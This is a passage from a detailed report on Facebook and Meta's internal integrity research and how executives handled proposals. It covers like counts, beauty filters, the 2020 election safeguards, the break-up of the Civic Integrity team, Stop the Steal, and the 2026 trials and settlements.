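Here "upstream" is the engagement expected from the person who sees the post, "downstream" is the engagement expected from others after a reshare, and the two γs are weights. An ordinary demotion of a suspect post lowers γ₁, which reduces the whole score, while de-amplification lowers γ₂, which reduces only the downstream part. The author argued that if Facebook wants as much engagement and as little harmful content as possible, it should penalise posts according to how likely they are to be harmful. A penalty on all downstream engagement would apply to harmless posts too, so Facebook would remove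 less harmful content for the same loss of engagement. Engineers would have a reason to avoid the penalty, because the company still judged their experiments by total engagement, including downstream engagement.

The first argument depends on software that can recognise harmful posts. Facebook's staff estimated that the company removed at most 5% of hate speech, and its classifiers missed a lot in some languages. When detection is this poor, a cruder change that does not rely on it may work better. The second argument is harder to answer, and it suggests that changing the ranking would not have been enough unless Facebook also changed how it judged its engineers.

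In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits. The integrity team had been making a similar argument since 2019, though the tests did not cover most other content.

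### Like counts

Instagram's researchers found that teenagers compared their like counts with other people's and felt bad when theirs were lower. In Project Daisy, the company tested hiding like counts on other people's posts while letting users see their own. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), the Harvard working paper on Haugen's documents, reports the results.

| Measure | Instagram | Facebook (tested in Australia) |
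|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% (± 0.9) | −0.23% (± 2.29) |
| Ad clicks | −0.92% (± 0.30) | −0.43% (± 0.31) |

On Instagram, the true loss of revenue was probably between 0.1% and 1.9%. On Facebook, the test was too small to show whether revenue fell. Teenagers on both platforms reported benefits for themselves and others, but users also found it harder to pick out popular posts. Older Facebook users had not worried much about likes in the first place.

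The researchers tentatively recommended launching on Instagram from 3 March 2020, but not on Facebook. They admitted that their findings did not strongly support a launch and called the decision "a judgment call". One argument in favour was the "overwhelmingly positive" reaction from policymakers, journalists and academics, so concern for the company's reputation helped this proposal. The feature did not launch in March. A later document set out two options: launch after more research and adjustments, or block the launch because the feature had missed commercial targets, including revenue.

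Massachusetts sued Meta in 2023 over harm to young users, and its complaint quotes internal documents to describe what happened next. Researchers again recommended hiding likes in October 2020, and Meta stopped funding the team late that year. Staff gave "non-trivial revenue impacts" as one reason against the feature. In May 2021, Facebook (2021) announced that users of Instagram, and soon of Facebook, could choose to hide like counts. One employee had already predicted that the vast majority would never change the setting. According to a document from that August, about 0.7% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

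These figures also show that about two thirds of people brought the counts back when Instagram hid them, so Mosseri had some basis for calling the feature polarising. He also told reporters that hiding the counts had changed how people felt much less than the company expected, according to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*. Massachusetts calls this kind of explanation false, because the tests had found that hiding the counts reduced negative social comparison. But a slide that employees showed Zuckerberg in 2020, which Screenagers quotes from the Journal, reported no change in "overall well-being measures". Both results can be true, since people can compare themselves with others less without feeling better overall.

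Revenue was clearly one consideration, and a former employee told the Harvard researchers that no change that could affect advertising this much would go ahead without Zuckerberg's approval. The evidence of benefit was fairly modest. Neither point explains why Meta did not hide the counts by default just for teenagers, who had benefited most and could still have turned them back on.

### Cosmetic-surgery filters

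In November 2019 Margaret Gould Stewart, the vice president of product design, asked other leaders to ban camera filters that imitate plastic surgery. Mental health experts had told the company that the filters could harm vulnerable users, especially girls. According to Massachusetts, every executive who answered agreed until Andrew Bosworth, another executive, wrote that Zuckerberg had questioned whether the filters did real harm and might want to look at the plan first.

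Stewart sent a page of research. Karina Newton, Instagram's head of policy, anticipated the objection about paternalism and thought it did not take the subject seriously enough, since the company would be "actively encouraging young girls into body dysmorphia", a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. Vishal Shah, who ran product at Instagram, also supported a ban, though he found the decision hard because it would lower usage. Staff prepared a paper drawing on 21 independent experts for a meeting with Zuckerberg on 2 April 2020. The meeting was cancelled the day before, and Zuckerberg rejected the ban by email. He wrote that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen "no data" that they were harmful. Stewart replied that she would support the decision but did not think it was right, given the risks.

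A Meta spokesperson disputed the allegation, according to The Hill's *Zuckerberg ‘vetoed,’ ‘ignored’ plans to boost teen well-being on Meta platforms*. Zuckerberg gave his own account to a Los Angeles jury in February 2026. *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that he considered a full ban "paternalistic". Meta let other people's filters stay but would not make or recommend such filters itself. WYSU (2026) quotes Zuckerberg calling this "the balance we came to to let people express themselves".

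Zuckerberg was right that expert opinion is not the same as data showing harm. But Facebook had already suspended the filters while it waited for a decision, so it could easily have collected data. It could have restored the filters for a random half of users and asked both halves, a few months later, how they felt about their faces. The free expression argument is also weaker for 13-year-olds than for adults, and the proposal's supporters were mainly worried about young girls.

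Massachusetts claims that Meta kept the filters because a ban would have reduced the time people spent on Instagram. The emails it quotes only partly support this. Shah expected a ban to lower usage but favoured it anyway, and by "demand" Zuckerberg could have meant users' wishes or Meta's interest in satisfying them.

Meta has since agreed to both changes for minors. Its proposed settlement with 51 attorneys general, which needed a court's approval, would ban visible like counts and cosmetic-procedure filters for users under 18 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026).

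### Requests for more staff

In April 2019 David Ginsberg, a vice president of product, asked Zuckerberg for more engineers to work on problematic use, loneliness and social comparison. Ginsberg cited growing evidence, particularly from the US, that the company's platforms had a negative effect on well-being on average. Susan Li, a senior finance executive, replied that the leadership had declined to fund the work.

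Clegg made a similar request in August 2021, after Instagram's well-being team approached him. He told Zuckerberg that the work was "under-staffed and fragmented" and that the company was "not on track to succeed" on problems such as bullying and self-harm. According to Massachusetts, Zuckerberg did not answer for months. In November Clegg sent a smaller request, and Li replied that staffing was too "constrained".

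In September 2021, between these two emails, Clegg publicly denied that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research. Raychoudhury, who wrote the rebuttal on Instagram and teenagers that month, told him privately afterwards that she felt "even more convinced" that Meta needed to make more progress on well-being in its products. Their public and private statements can both be true, because a company can read research carefully and still do too little about it. Emily Dalton Smith, a vice president of product, similarly thought that Meta had invested heavily in research and that its biggest gap was getting the results into product plans.

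Every large company turns down requests for staff, including good ones. The complaint doesn't include how many engineers the teams asked for or what Meta hired people to do instead, and readers would need both to judge these refusals.

### What Facebook approved

Rosen's reply in May 2020 accused the Journal of ignoring most of what Facebook had done. He wrote that the article relied on "a couple of isolated initiatives we decided against", while the company's research had informed dozens of other changes. Among other things, Facebook had:

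- reduced clickbait headlines and links to misleading or spammy pages
- stopped recommending pages and groups that repeatedly broke its rules or shared false news, shown their posts to fewer people, and prevented them from earning money
- started a fact-checking programme in December 2016, which by 2020 had more than 60 partners working in over 50 languages
- removed billions of fake accounts.

He added that some measures had come "at the expense of revenues", but did not say which ones or how much they had cost. In *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2019), Facebook had already announced a Group Quality feature and expanded the range of content that the Associated Press would check. Horwitz and Seetharaman themselves mention some partial victories, including penalties for publishers that repeatedly shared false news and a boost for stories that appealed to a broad range of users.

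These were substantial changes, and the refused proposals alone give a poor idea of what the integrity teams achieved. But Rosen's first example was the 2018 ranking change that favoured posts from friends and family. By 2020 Facebook's data scientists had warned repeatedly that this change rewarded divisive posts, so a list of measures against polarisation that includes it should mention those warnings.

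Most of the measures on the list also dealt with material that broke a rule or that fact-checkers had rated false. Common Ground, Sparing Sharing and the wider downstream change would have affected posts that Facebook allowed. Managers had made this distinction in September 2018, when they told News Feed staff that the company would not suppress hostile content about groups unless it violated a specific rule. Facebook sometimes did limit the spread of allowed posts, as when it reduced downstream MSI for politics and health, but proposals to do so seem to have been much harder to get approved.

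### How often growth was decisive

Haugen told the Senate that Facebook's leaders would not make necessary changes because they "put their immense profits before people", as Hendrix reported. One of her disclosures, which Snopes (2021) quotes, alleges that the company avoided or reversed measures it knew were effective because they reduced growth. The best-documented cases give these claims mixed support.

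| Proposal | Outcome | Main objection | Evidence that growth mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Ground | Largely shelved | Paternalism | Staff predicted lower engagement |
| Sparing Sharing | Approved at a fifth of its weighting | Unfair to keen sharers; effect on conservatives | None reported |
| Wider cut to downstream MSI | Not launched in 2020 | Possible loss of MSI | Zuckerberg's condition, in Stepanov's memo |
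| Demoting posts "bad for the world" | Approved in a weaker form | Fewer sessions | The team's own summary |
| Group recommendations, July 2020 | Vetoed | Accusations of political bias | None reported |
| "Correct the record" | Not extended | Effect on the right; poor results, according to Rosen | None; Rosen denies it |
| "Hate bait" | Used on groups only | Effect on the right; unfair to publishers, according to Rosen | None; Rosen denies it |
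| Hiding like counts | Optional setting | Mixed opinions and modest benefits | Loss of revenue of about 1% |
| Cosmetic-surgery filters | Allowed but not recommended | Free expression; no data on harm | One executive expected lower usage |
| More well-being staff | Refused in 2019 and 2021 | Limited staff | None direct |

Concern about growth was the main recorded objection in two of the ten cases and one of several considerations in the decision on likes. Fear of a political reaction appears in four cases, though the company disputes two of those. In the remaining cases, executives cited principle, weak evidence or a shortage of staff.

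This count probably understates the importance of growth. Political trouble can lead to regulation, which costs money, so the fear of seeming biased was partly a commercial concern. Executives may also cite a principle when they are worried about losing revenue. And growth could affect a proposal before it reached an executive. The researchers in the "bad for the world" test designed the weaker version themselves. A team that has learned which proposals fail will stop writing them, so the record will contain no refusals of those proposals.

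In another example from the Massachusetts complaint, Meta's researchers tested ways to recommend less harmful content to teenagers. They saw "a meaningful drop in exposure" but also "a clear engagement cost", and the company did not adopt the changes. The complaint does not give the size of either effect, so readers cannot judge whether Meta turned down a large benefit to avoid a small loss.

### Why there is no refusal rate

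Outsiders cannot tell from the ten proposals in the table whether executives blocked most of what the integrity teams wanted or approved nearly all of it, because they don't know how many other proposals executives approved. Executives turned down about five of the ten more or less outright and weakened the other five. If they considered 15 proposals in total and approved the rest, they turned down 33%, or 67% if weakened proposals are included. If they considered 500 and approved the rest, those figures fall to 1% and 2%.

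Collecting more examples of rejected proposals would not show how many were approved. Employees are more likely to tell a reporter about a proposal that an executive rejected than about one that launched quietly, and lawyers suing Meta have no reason to quote approvals. Rosen cited "dozens" of changes but did not say how many had gone through the review as proposals from integrity teams. Some items on his list, such as new privacy settings, were not changes to ranking.

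Even an accurate approval rate could mislead, because it would count a small change to spam filtering the same as a change to the whole News Feed. Meta could approve 95% of proposals and still reject the few that would have made the most difference. Testing for this would require the company's record of every proposal that reached the review, with its measured effects on harm and engagement. Researchers could then compare proposals that reduced harm by about the same amount and see whether those that reduced engagement more were rejected more often.

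## How the teams were reorganised and dissolved

Executives could also weaken integrity work without rejecting a proposal, by changing a team's goals, moving its staff or closing it. Facebook did all three between 2018 and 2020.

Facebook changed the teams' goals before it reorganised them. Horwitz and Seetharaman reported that managers told News Feed staff in September 2018 that priorities were shifting "away from societal good to individual value". The shift didn't close any team, but it made some findings harder to use. A researcher who found that hostile posts were dividing a country had identified a harm to society, but would now probably have to show that the posts broke a rule or that individual users disliked them.

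Cox, one of the teams' most senior supporters, left in 2019. He had already lost most of his arguments over Common Ground and integrity ranking, so his exit does not explain how those were decided. He later returned, and Fortune (2022) covered him in an article on Meta's top executives. Common Ground had disbanded by May 2020. Its members came from several parts of the company, so they may have gone back to their old jobs.

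Civic Integrity, meanwhile, grew from about 200 people when Facebook recruited Haugen in 2019, according to Fortune, to about 300 by the end of 2020. Facebook reorganised it in February 2020, just after the Iowa caucuses, in a fairly ordinary reshuffle. Haugen told the House January 6th Committee that the change put more people on software for the company's war rooms, which Facebook called Integrated Product Operations Centers. Her engineers got a new manager because the old one had no background in data or AI. Civic Integrity kept its leader, Chakrabarti, and its mission to make Facebook's platforms "safe and trusted for civic engagement".

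Haugen also recalled hearing at a meeting that Facebook funded Civic Integrity from its antitrust budget, because of a feeling that badly mishandling the 2020 election might lead the government to break up the company. She had no document to support this. If it is true, Facebook funded the team partly to protect itself during one election, and had less reason to pay for it afterwards.

### The break-the-glass measures

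For the 2020 election, Facebook prepared temporary limits on the spread of content, which it called break-the-glass measures. Brian Fishman, who ran the company's policy on terrorist and hate groups, told the House January 6th Select Committee that most of the measures let Facebook's software act against posts with less certainty than it normally required (*Interview of Brian Fishman*, 2022). This caught more dangerous posts but also suppressed a lot of legitimate speech.

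The cost of a low threshold also depends on how much dangerous content there is. In this invented example, the software checks 10,000 posts.

| Setting | Posts inciting violence | Of these, demoted | Harmless posts demoted | Share of demotions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal threshold | 100 | 20 | 2 | 91% |
| Emergency threshold | 100 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| Emergency threshold, after the danger has faded | 20 | 12 | 140 | 8% |

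The software works the same way in the last two rows, but in the last row only about one demotion in thirteen is correct. Facebook therefore had a legitimate reason to end the measures at some point, and the dispute is about when.

Facebook dismantled many of its election safeguards by mid-December, according to Fortune (2021), though it kept a war room open until after the inauguration. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) describes an internal spreadsheet listing as many as 22 measures that the company rolled back at some point after the election. Outsiders could see a few of the changes as they happened. Instagram had removed the "recent" tab from its hashtag pages in the US to slow the spread of false claims in the last days before the vote. The Markup (2020) noted that the tab was back in early December. Facebook kept its ban on political advertising longer, except for users in Georgia,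 which had two Senate runoffs on 5 January.

Haugen told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that Facebook changed the settings back "to prioritize growth over safety". In the company's reply, published in CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report*, Lena Pietsch said that Facebook had adjusted the measures based on signals on the platform and information from law enforcement, and that "the measures we did need remained in place through February".

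Some evidence supports Pietsch. Facebook had been limiting how fast people could add new friends to certain groups, and on 10 December staff wrote that the election and protest groups had died down. Most of the groups the limit was now slowing were for sales or holiday parties. Fishman, who disagreed with the rollback, said Facebook had based it on real data showing that several kinds of problems were declining.

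But those data came from Facebook's own platform, and Fishman thought relying on them was the mistake. His team also watched other sites, including Telegram, Parler and TheDonald.win, because threats often appeared there first. He would have accepted the wrongly suppressed posts until the inauguration on 20 January. Some signals on Facebook, such as user reports, were also unreliable for judging the threat. People who agree with a violent post are less likely to report it, and Facebook's data scientists had already found administrators of large political groups threatening to ban anyone who reported one.

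Pietsch's claim that Facebook kept the measures it needed is hard to accept in full, because the company reinstated break-the-glass measures on 6 January. The evidence doesn't fully support Haugen's explanation either. The rollback may well have helped groups grow, but neither the spreadsheet, as described, nor Fishman's account shows that executives ended the measures for that reason.

### The break-up of Civic Integrity

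On 2 December 2020, a month after the election, Facebook told staff in internal memos that it was dispersing Civic Integrity. The Information, which saw the memos, reported that the team's members would join a larger organisation called Central Integrity, under Guy Rosen. Chakrabarti was on leave, and the company expected him to look for a new role when he returned.

Facebook later told VICE News that it had not disbanded the team but had "integrated their work into a more cohesive, larger organization", with the aim of expanding it. VICE News also reported that Haugen told *60 Minutes* the change was when she stopped trusting the company to invest what was needed "to keep Facebook from being dangerous".

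Fishman gave a less dramatic explanation. He said many people at Facebook knew that Civic Integrity did not always get along with similar teams, and that technology companies love to reorganise. The team wanted to go further than others in changing the recommendation systems. It also had its own engineers, so it could build things without asking anyone, and other teams complained that it did not consult them. Fishman had worked little with the team and called this "effectively, hearsay". If this is accurate, the team's independence was also an advantage, because a team whose proposals often annoy other departments will probably get more done if it does not need to borrow their engineers.

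Several integrity staff resigned around this time. BuzzFeed News obtained the farewell posts of four people who had left within a few weeks:

- Nick Inzucchi, a product designer in Civic Integrity, objected to the company's faith in automated moderation. "AI will not save us," he wrote.
- A data scientist who had worked on violence and incitement listed the ten American pages whose posts drew the most hateful comments. All belonged to conservative outlets or personalities, and the data scientist wrote that Facebook rewarded them "fantastically" for it.
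- A data scientist with more than five years at the company had seen "a dozen proposals" to measure the quality of news content weakened or killed because they affected conservatives more.
- A member of the policy organisation wrote that right-leaning American accounts were far more likely to spread misinformation and engage in hate speech.

The reorganisation was probably not the main reason for all four departures, because these complaints are mostly about how Facebook handled American politics, and the policy employee had left in November, before the break-up. The posts also contained some praise. The data scientist who worked on violence thought that the company's real-time monitoring had improved and that dozens of interventions had helped to keep the election calm. User reports of violence and incitement peaked at around 50,000 in the days after the vote, compared with more than 125,000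 on the worst day of the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The data scientist also advised Facebook to double the number of integrity staff.

Joe Osborne replied that the company had made "massive integrity investments" over four years. He said it still had people dedicated to elections and would extend the civic team's work to other subjects.

### The weeks before 6 January

The best evidence that the break-up caused confusion is Haugen's account of who could open an operations centre for a crisis. When Civic Integrity existed, she said, Chakrabarti would have decided. After the break-up she did not know whose decision it was, and guessed that it was Rosen's. A planning document of 11 December set aside the week of 4 to 8 January for performance reviews, when employees often stop other work to write about their colleagues. Somebody senior could have postponed the reviews.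 But Haugen was inferring what might have happened from a calendar, and did not name anyone who missed a warning because of the reviews.

Facebook had an operations centre running in the week of 6 January. Fishman recalled that over the preceding weekend his team saw talk on other sites become more specific about the Capitol. The centre was already preparing for high alert on 5 January, the day of the Georgia runoffs, and he and his colleagues persuaded its managers to extend the alert by a day. Staff later joked about "an unexpected 3 weeks" on alert. Haugen took "unexpected" to mean that nobody had been watching closely in the second half of December. Fishman said that his team had been worried all month, particularly after violence in Washington on 12 December. The two accounts could both be true if one specialised team was watching while the larger election effort had wound down.

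Training material for the centre, with an agenda dated 12 January, set out how staff should prioritise problems. They were to consider how severe a problem was and how easily people could discover it, and the guidance included likely media coverage and damage to Facebook's reputation as well as offline harm. Haugen thought this was typical of the company's integrity work. Giving priority to posts that many people can find is reasonable because they can do more damage, but a plot in a private group may be very dangerous even though it is hard to find.

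Fishman had pressed Facebook to remove more Stop the Steal groups and still thinks that would have been right, but he doubts it would have prevented the attack on the Capitol. He argues that Trump's supporters were also hearing that the election was stolen on Fox News, on Twitter and from mainstream conservative commentators, and that Facebook would have had to remove much of the conservative movement to suppress the claim. Fishman's own team was responsible for violent groups, so he has some incentive to believe that more action would have made no difference. However, he had left the company by the time of the interview, in which he also criticised several of its decisions.

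### The Stop the Steal report

In March 2021 an internal Facebook task force wrote a report on how the Stop the Steal movement had grown, and BuzzFeed News obtained and published the full text in April. The first Stop the Steal group appeared on election night, and Facebook removed it on 5 November for violence and hate in the comments. New groups replaced it at once. BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* counted 66 that were still active on 8 January, two days after the attack on the Capitol.

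The task force compared these groups with all groups on civic subjects.

| Share of groups with at least five of the following | All civic groups | Stop the Steal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Comments with white supremacist terms | 0.13% | More than 4% |
| Pieces of content inciting violence | 0.89% | Nearly 43% |

Active groups reach five pieces of any kind of content sooner than quiet ones, so the Stop the Steal groups' activity probably explains part of the difference. But activity alone can't easily explain a nearly fiftyfold gap in violent content, and that gap would have justified a closer look at the movement as a whole.

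A small number of people did much of the recruiting. The news article gives the impression that 137 "super-inviters" brought in 67% of the members of the largest groups, but the text of the report gives a smaller role to them. Invitations of all kinds produced 67% of joins, and 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations. If people accepted invitations from everyone at the same rate, then

0.67 × 0.30 ≈ 0.20,

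so the heaviest inviters accounted for about one join in five. Another third of members joined without an invitation. The movement was therefore partly an organised campaign and partly a popular one, and that made it difficult for Facebook to decide what to do. The company had capped invitations at 100 per person per day, but at that rate someone could still invite 500 people in five days.

Facebook's internal report on "Stop the Steal" called the company's enforcement "piecemeal". Staff had judged each group and page separately, and acted only when one broke enough rules. The company had few policies on attempts to delegitimise an election. It was used to removing networks of fake accounts, but most people in this movement were real and used their own names. Facebook also classified "Stop the Steal" and "Storm the Capitol" differently, so reviewers could not combine a group's offences under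 the two classifications.

Most of these weaknesses existed before the break-up. In mid-November, while Civic Integrity was still intact, an internal analysis linked about half of the top civic groups to delegitimising the election and listed Stop the Steal groups that were still running. Keeping the team together would not by itself have given Facebook a policy for dealing with them. But the authors blamed "seams between policy areas", and a team responsible for all political harm was well placed to fix those. Facebook gave the team's members new managers in December, which was a bad time for the change.

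The report is also evidence that Facebook kept some of the expertise. It describes new tools for tracing how a slogan spread through a network. Haugen, by then in the new organisation, was in a working group with the data scientist who developed one of them. Staff used what they had learned to contain the Patriot Party, a movement that grew out of Stop the Steal and recruited from it. They limited groups that many people joined after Facebook closed their old ones.

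Facebook said that this was "not a definitive report" but the work of one of many teams. Fishman similarly said that internal reviews often define terms differently and use slightly different data. The company also denied that the findings contradicted Zuckerberg, who had told Congress in March that Facebook "made our services inhospitable to those who might do harm". It pointed out that he had admitted missing some content. That is a fair description of his testimony, but "inhospitable" fits poorly with the fact that, for a time, almost all of the fastest-growing groups on the service belonged to Stop the Steal.

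### What the break-up changed

Haugen and other critics say that Facebook removed the group best able to make unwelcome arguments. Facebook says that it spread the group's expertise more widely and kept investing.

The reporting lines are the best-documented part of the reorganisation. Rosen already ran integrity work before December 2020, and Chakrabarti took instructions from him. The break-up therefore left the staff under the same vice president but removed the level below him, where one person had led a team that worked only on political and societal harm. After that, proposals about elections had to compete with other integrity work before they reached Rosen. Fishman found Rosen helpful in resolving bureaucratic disputes. Haugen believed that Rosen had come from the growth team, though she told the committee to check.

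About 300 people moved, but Facebook did not say how many of them kept working on elections or political harm. Pietsch's figures of more than 40 teams and over 35,000 people cover all the company's safety and security work, so they do not show how many stayed on that work either. Even if all 300 had kept their job titles, managers with wider goals could have given them different work.

Zuckerberg met regularly with the 2020 election team, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*. The title describes his priorities in 2022. By then the company had changed its name and strategy as well as breaking up the civic team, so the break-up may not fully explain the shift. Whether civic staff saw less of him in the first months of 2021 is not documented.

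Retention is easy to misjudge from farewell posts. If 10% of a company's employees leave in an ordinary year, a team of 300 would lose two or three people a month and the larger integrity organisation would lose more, so four departures in a few weeks would not be unusual. Who left matters more than how many, and the civic team lost its founder as leader and, by May 2021, Haugen too. Nobody can show that the break-up drove people out unless Facebook publishes how many of the 300 were still there a year later, compared with similar teams.

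The critics are right that political harm no longer had its own team or a dedicated leader. That probably made it easier for executives to overlook the subject, especially in the weeks when nobody was sure who had taken over from Chakrabarti. But Facebook's staff were still studying these problems in early 2021, which does not fit the stronger claim that the company had lost the ability to do so.

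### After 2021

Editor & Publisher reports that by the 2022 midterm elections, roughly 60 people at Meta were focused primarily on elections, while others divided their time. The 2020 team had included more than 300 people from across the company. The figures are not quite comparable, because a presidential election needs more staff and the 60 exclude people who worked on elections part of the time. Even so, a fall of about 80% in dedicated staff is hard to reconcile with Facebook's statement that it had reorganised the work to expand it. *Facebook Election Backsliding*, by Accountable Tech, an advocacy group critical of the company, says that Facebook had also rolled back many safeguards from 2020.

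In September 2022 Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team as well. Margaret Gould Stewart, the vice president who had asked other leaders to ban cosmetic-surgery filters, had set it up in 2018. Its roughly two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts, consulted outside specialists and users and looked for possible harm in new products before launch. Taylor (2022) reported in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that Meta said it remained committed to the team's aims and would move most of the staff to other roles, though it did not guarantee everyone a job.

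Cost-cutting is a plausible reason for that closure. Meta had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, its shares had lost more than half their value that year, and Zuckerberg had said that teams would shrink. But a team of two dozen costs a company of Meta's size very little. When executives need to save money, a small group that reviews other people's products is easy to cut because no product stops working without it.

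Meta's changes to moderation in 2025 affected systems as well as staff. Platformer reported that the company had shut down effective systems it had built to reduce the reach of fake news. In 2020, Rosen had cited reducing the reach of false posts, among other measures, as proof that Facebook acted on its research. A company can keep using a team's systems after dispersing the team, as Facebook did for some time after December 2020, but that protection lasts only as long as executives want to keep the systems running.

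## What testimony and trials have added since 2021

Much of what the public has learned about Meta's harm research since Haugen left has come from lawsuits. Her documents contained relatively little about why executives refused proposals, but a company facing a lawsuit has to hand over relevant files, including executives' emails. The Massachusetts complaint, for example, quotes the email in which Zuckerberg rejected a ban on cosmetic-surgery filters.

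Trials also let each side question the other's witnesses under oath, while readers of a leaked document rarely hear the person responsible answer for it. In Tennessee, a Meta safety executive admitted that she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but said there was so far no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use", according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*. In California, lawyers for the states questioned Mosseri about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. They accused him of promoting it in public when very few teenagers used it, according to Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

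At trial, a jury or judge can decide a disputed fact, which a newspaper cannot. But jurors answer only the questions put to them, and no jury had to decide, for instance, whether Instagram's body image survey was sound. Plaintiffs' lawyers also pick the exhibits most likely to win, so the files that come out at a trial, like Haugen's, are not a random sample. When the parties settle, no judge or jury decides the disputed facts.

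### New Mexico

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 under the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. He accused the company of hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about their effect on children's mental health. State investigators had opened accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and Meta's response. During the nearly seven-week trial, jurors also saw Meta's internal correspondence and reports on child safety.

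CBS News' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* reports that jurors considered whether specific statements about safety by Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, had misled users. They also had a checklist of things Meta had allegedly known and failed to disclose, including its trouble enforcing the ban on users under 13, how common content about teenage suicide was, and how its algorithms favoured sensational or harmful posts.

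Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive, testified in both the New Mexico and Los Angeles trials. In his view, the damning findings in Meta's research seemed to contradict how the company portrayed itself in public (Vanian, 2026, *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*). New Mexico's case relied heavily on that contradiction.

Meta's lawyers replied that the company discloses the risks and works to remove harmful material, though some gets through. One of them, Kevin Huff, told jurors that Meta invests in safety because it is right and good for business. On 24 March 2026 the jury found thousands of violations and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal.

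Judge Bryan Biedscheid then ruled on 6 August, without a jury, that Meta had created a public nuisance, which roughly means a condition that harms public health or safety. According to Gil (2026), in *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*, he ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to remedy the harm, which brought the total to $942 million. For users under 18 in New Mexico, Meta must also hide like counts by default, restrict notifications overnight and during school hours, and limit time on Facebook and Instagram to a combined 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

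Biedscheid called the platforms "a significant contributing factor" in the mental health crisis among the state's young people, though he wrote that Meta was "not alone". His ruling goes further than the jury's verdict because it covers the platforms' effect on young people in general as well as what Meta told the public. But it is one judge's view of the evidence in one state, and Meta plans to appeal. In October 2026, in a separate case, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $25 billion for misleading the public about data privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

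### Los Angeles

The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury decided a lawsuit against Meta and Google, which owns YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. She said she had constantly compared herself with others and developed depression and body dysmorphia. Her lawyers argued that the companies had designed their products negligently. They focused on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and beauty filters because Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

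Some of the documents in the trial were about attracting children. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes one: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, an 11-year-old was four times as likely to return to Instagram as to a rival app, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. K.G.M.'s lead lawyer also showed jurors documents that he said proved senior officials knew their products were harming young people.

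Zuckerberg testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. Meta and Google pointed to K.G.M.'s medical records, which described emotional and physical abuse at home, and stressed that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems.

The jurors had to decide whether the plaintiff's compulsive use of the apps was a "substantial factor" in her illness, even if the apps were not the only cause, and whether defective design was to blame for her distress. On 25 March they found Meta and Google negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July Meta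 appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

An illness can have several substantial factors, so jurors could believe much of what Meta said about K.G.M.'s home life and still find against the company. For the same reason, the verdict doesn't show how often or how badly Instagram harms other teenagers. Lawyers on both sides cared about the verdict mainly because the case was a bellwether, a test case that helps them estimate what about 2,000 similar lawsuits are worth.

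### Cases that ended early

None of the four large trials of 2026 ended in a verdict for Meta. Meta came closest to a win in July, when a Florida teenager dropped his case a few days before it was due to go to trial as the second Los Angeles test case. But *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube, TikTok and Snap had already settled with him. He therefore had less to gain from a long trial against Meta, so his decision is weak evidence that his claim lacked merit.

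In May, Meta settled the first test case over costs that schools attribute to social media. The Star's *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) describes the plaintiff, Breathitt in Kentucky, as a small district with about 1,600 students. The social media companies together paid the district $27 million, according to Bloomberg's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026). That is roughly $17,000 per student. A brief in the same group of cases revealed Project Mercury, but because of the settlement, no jury in the Breathitt case will decide whether that study was as flawed as Meta says.

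Tennessee's case went much further before it settled. The state's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, sued under its consumer protection law and accused Meta of concealing harm to teenagers' mental health. At the opening on 27 July, he argued that Meta's staff had learned a great deal from its research programme, but that for the public the "warning never came", according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*. Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits* reports that Meta's first witness, the executive in charge of Instagram's algorithm, testified that protecting children also protects the company's profits.

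Meta settled with most of the states at once on 26 August, when the Tennessee trial was near its end. Tennessee will receive $751.9 million. The jury had heard about four weeks of evidence on almost the same question that critics of Meta's research ask, whether the company hid its findings, but did not reach a verdict before the settlement.

### The states' trial in Oakland

That settlement came out of a federal trial that opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey represented a larger group of states. They claimed that Meta had broken state consumer protection laws by misleading the public about risks it knew of, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) by collecting data about children under 13 without their parents' consent.

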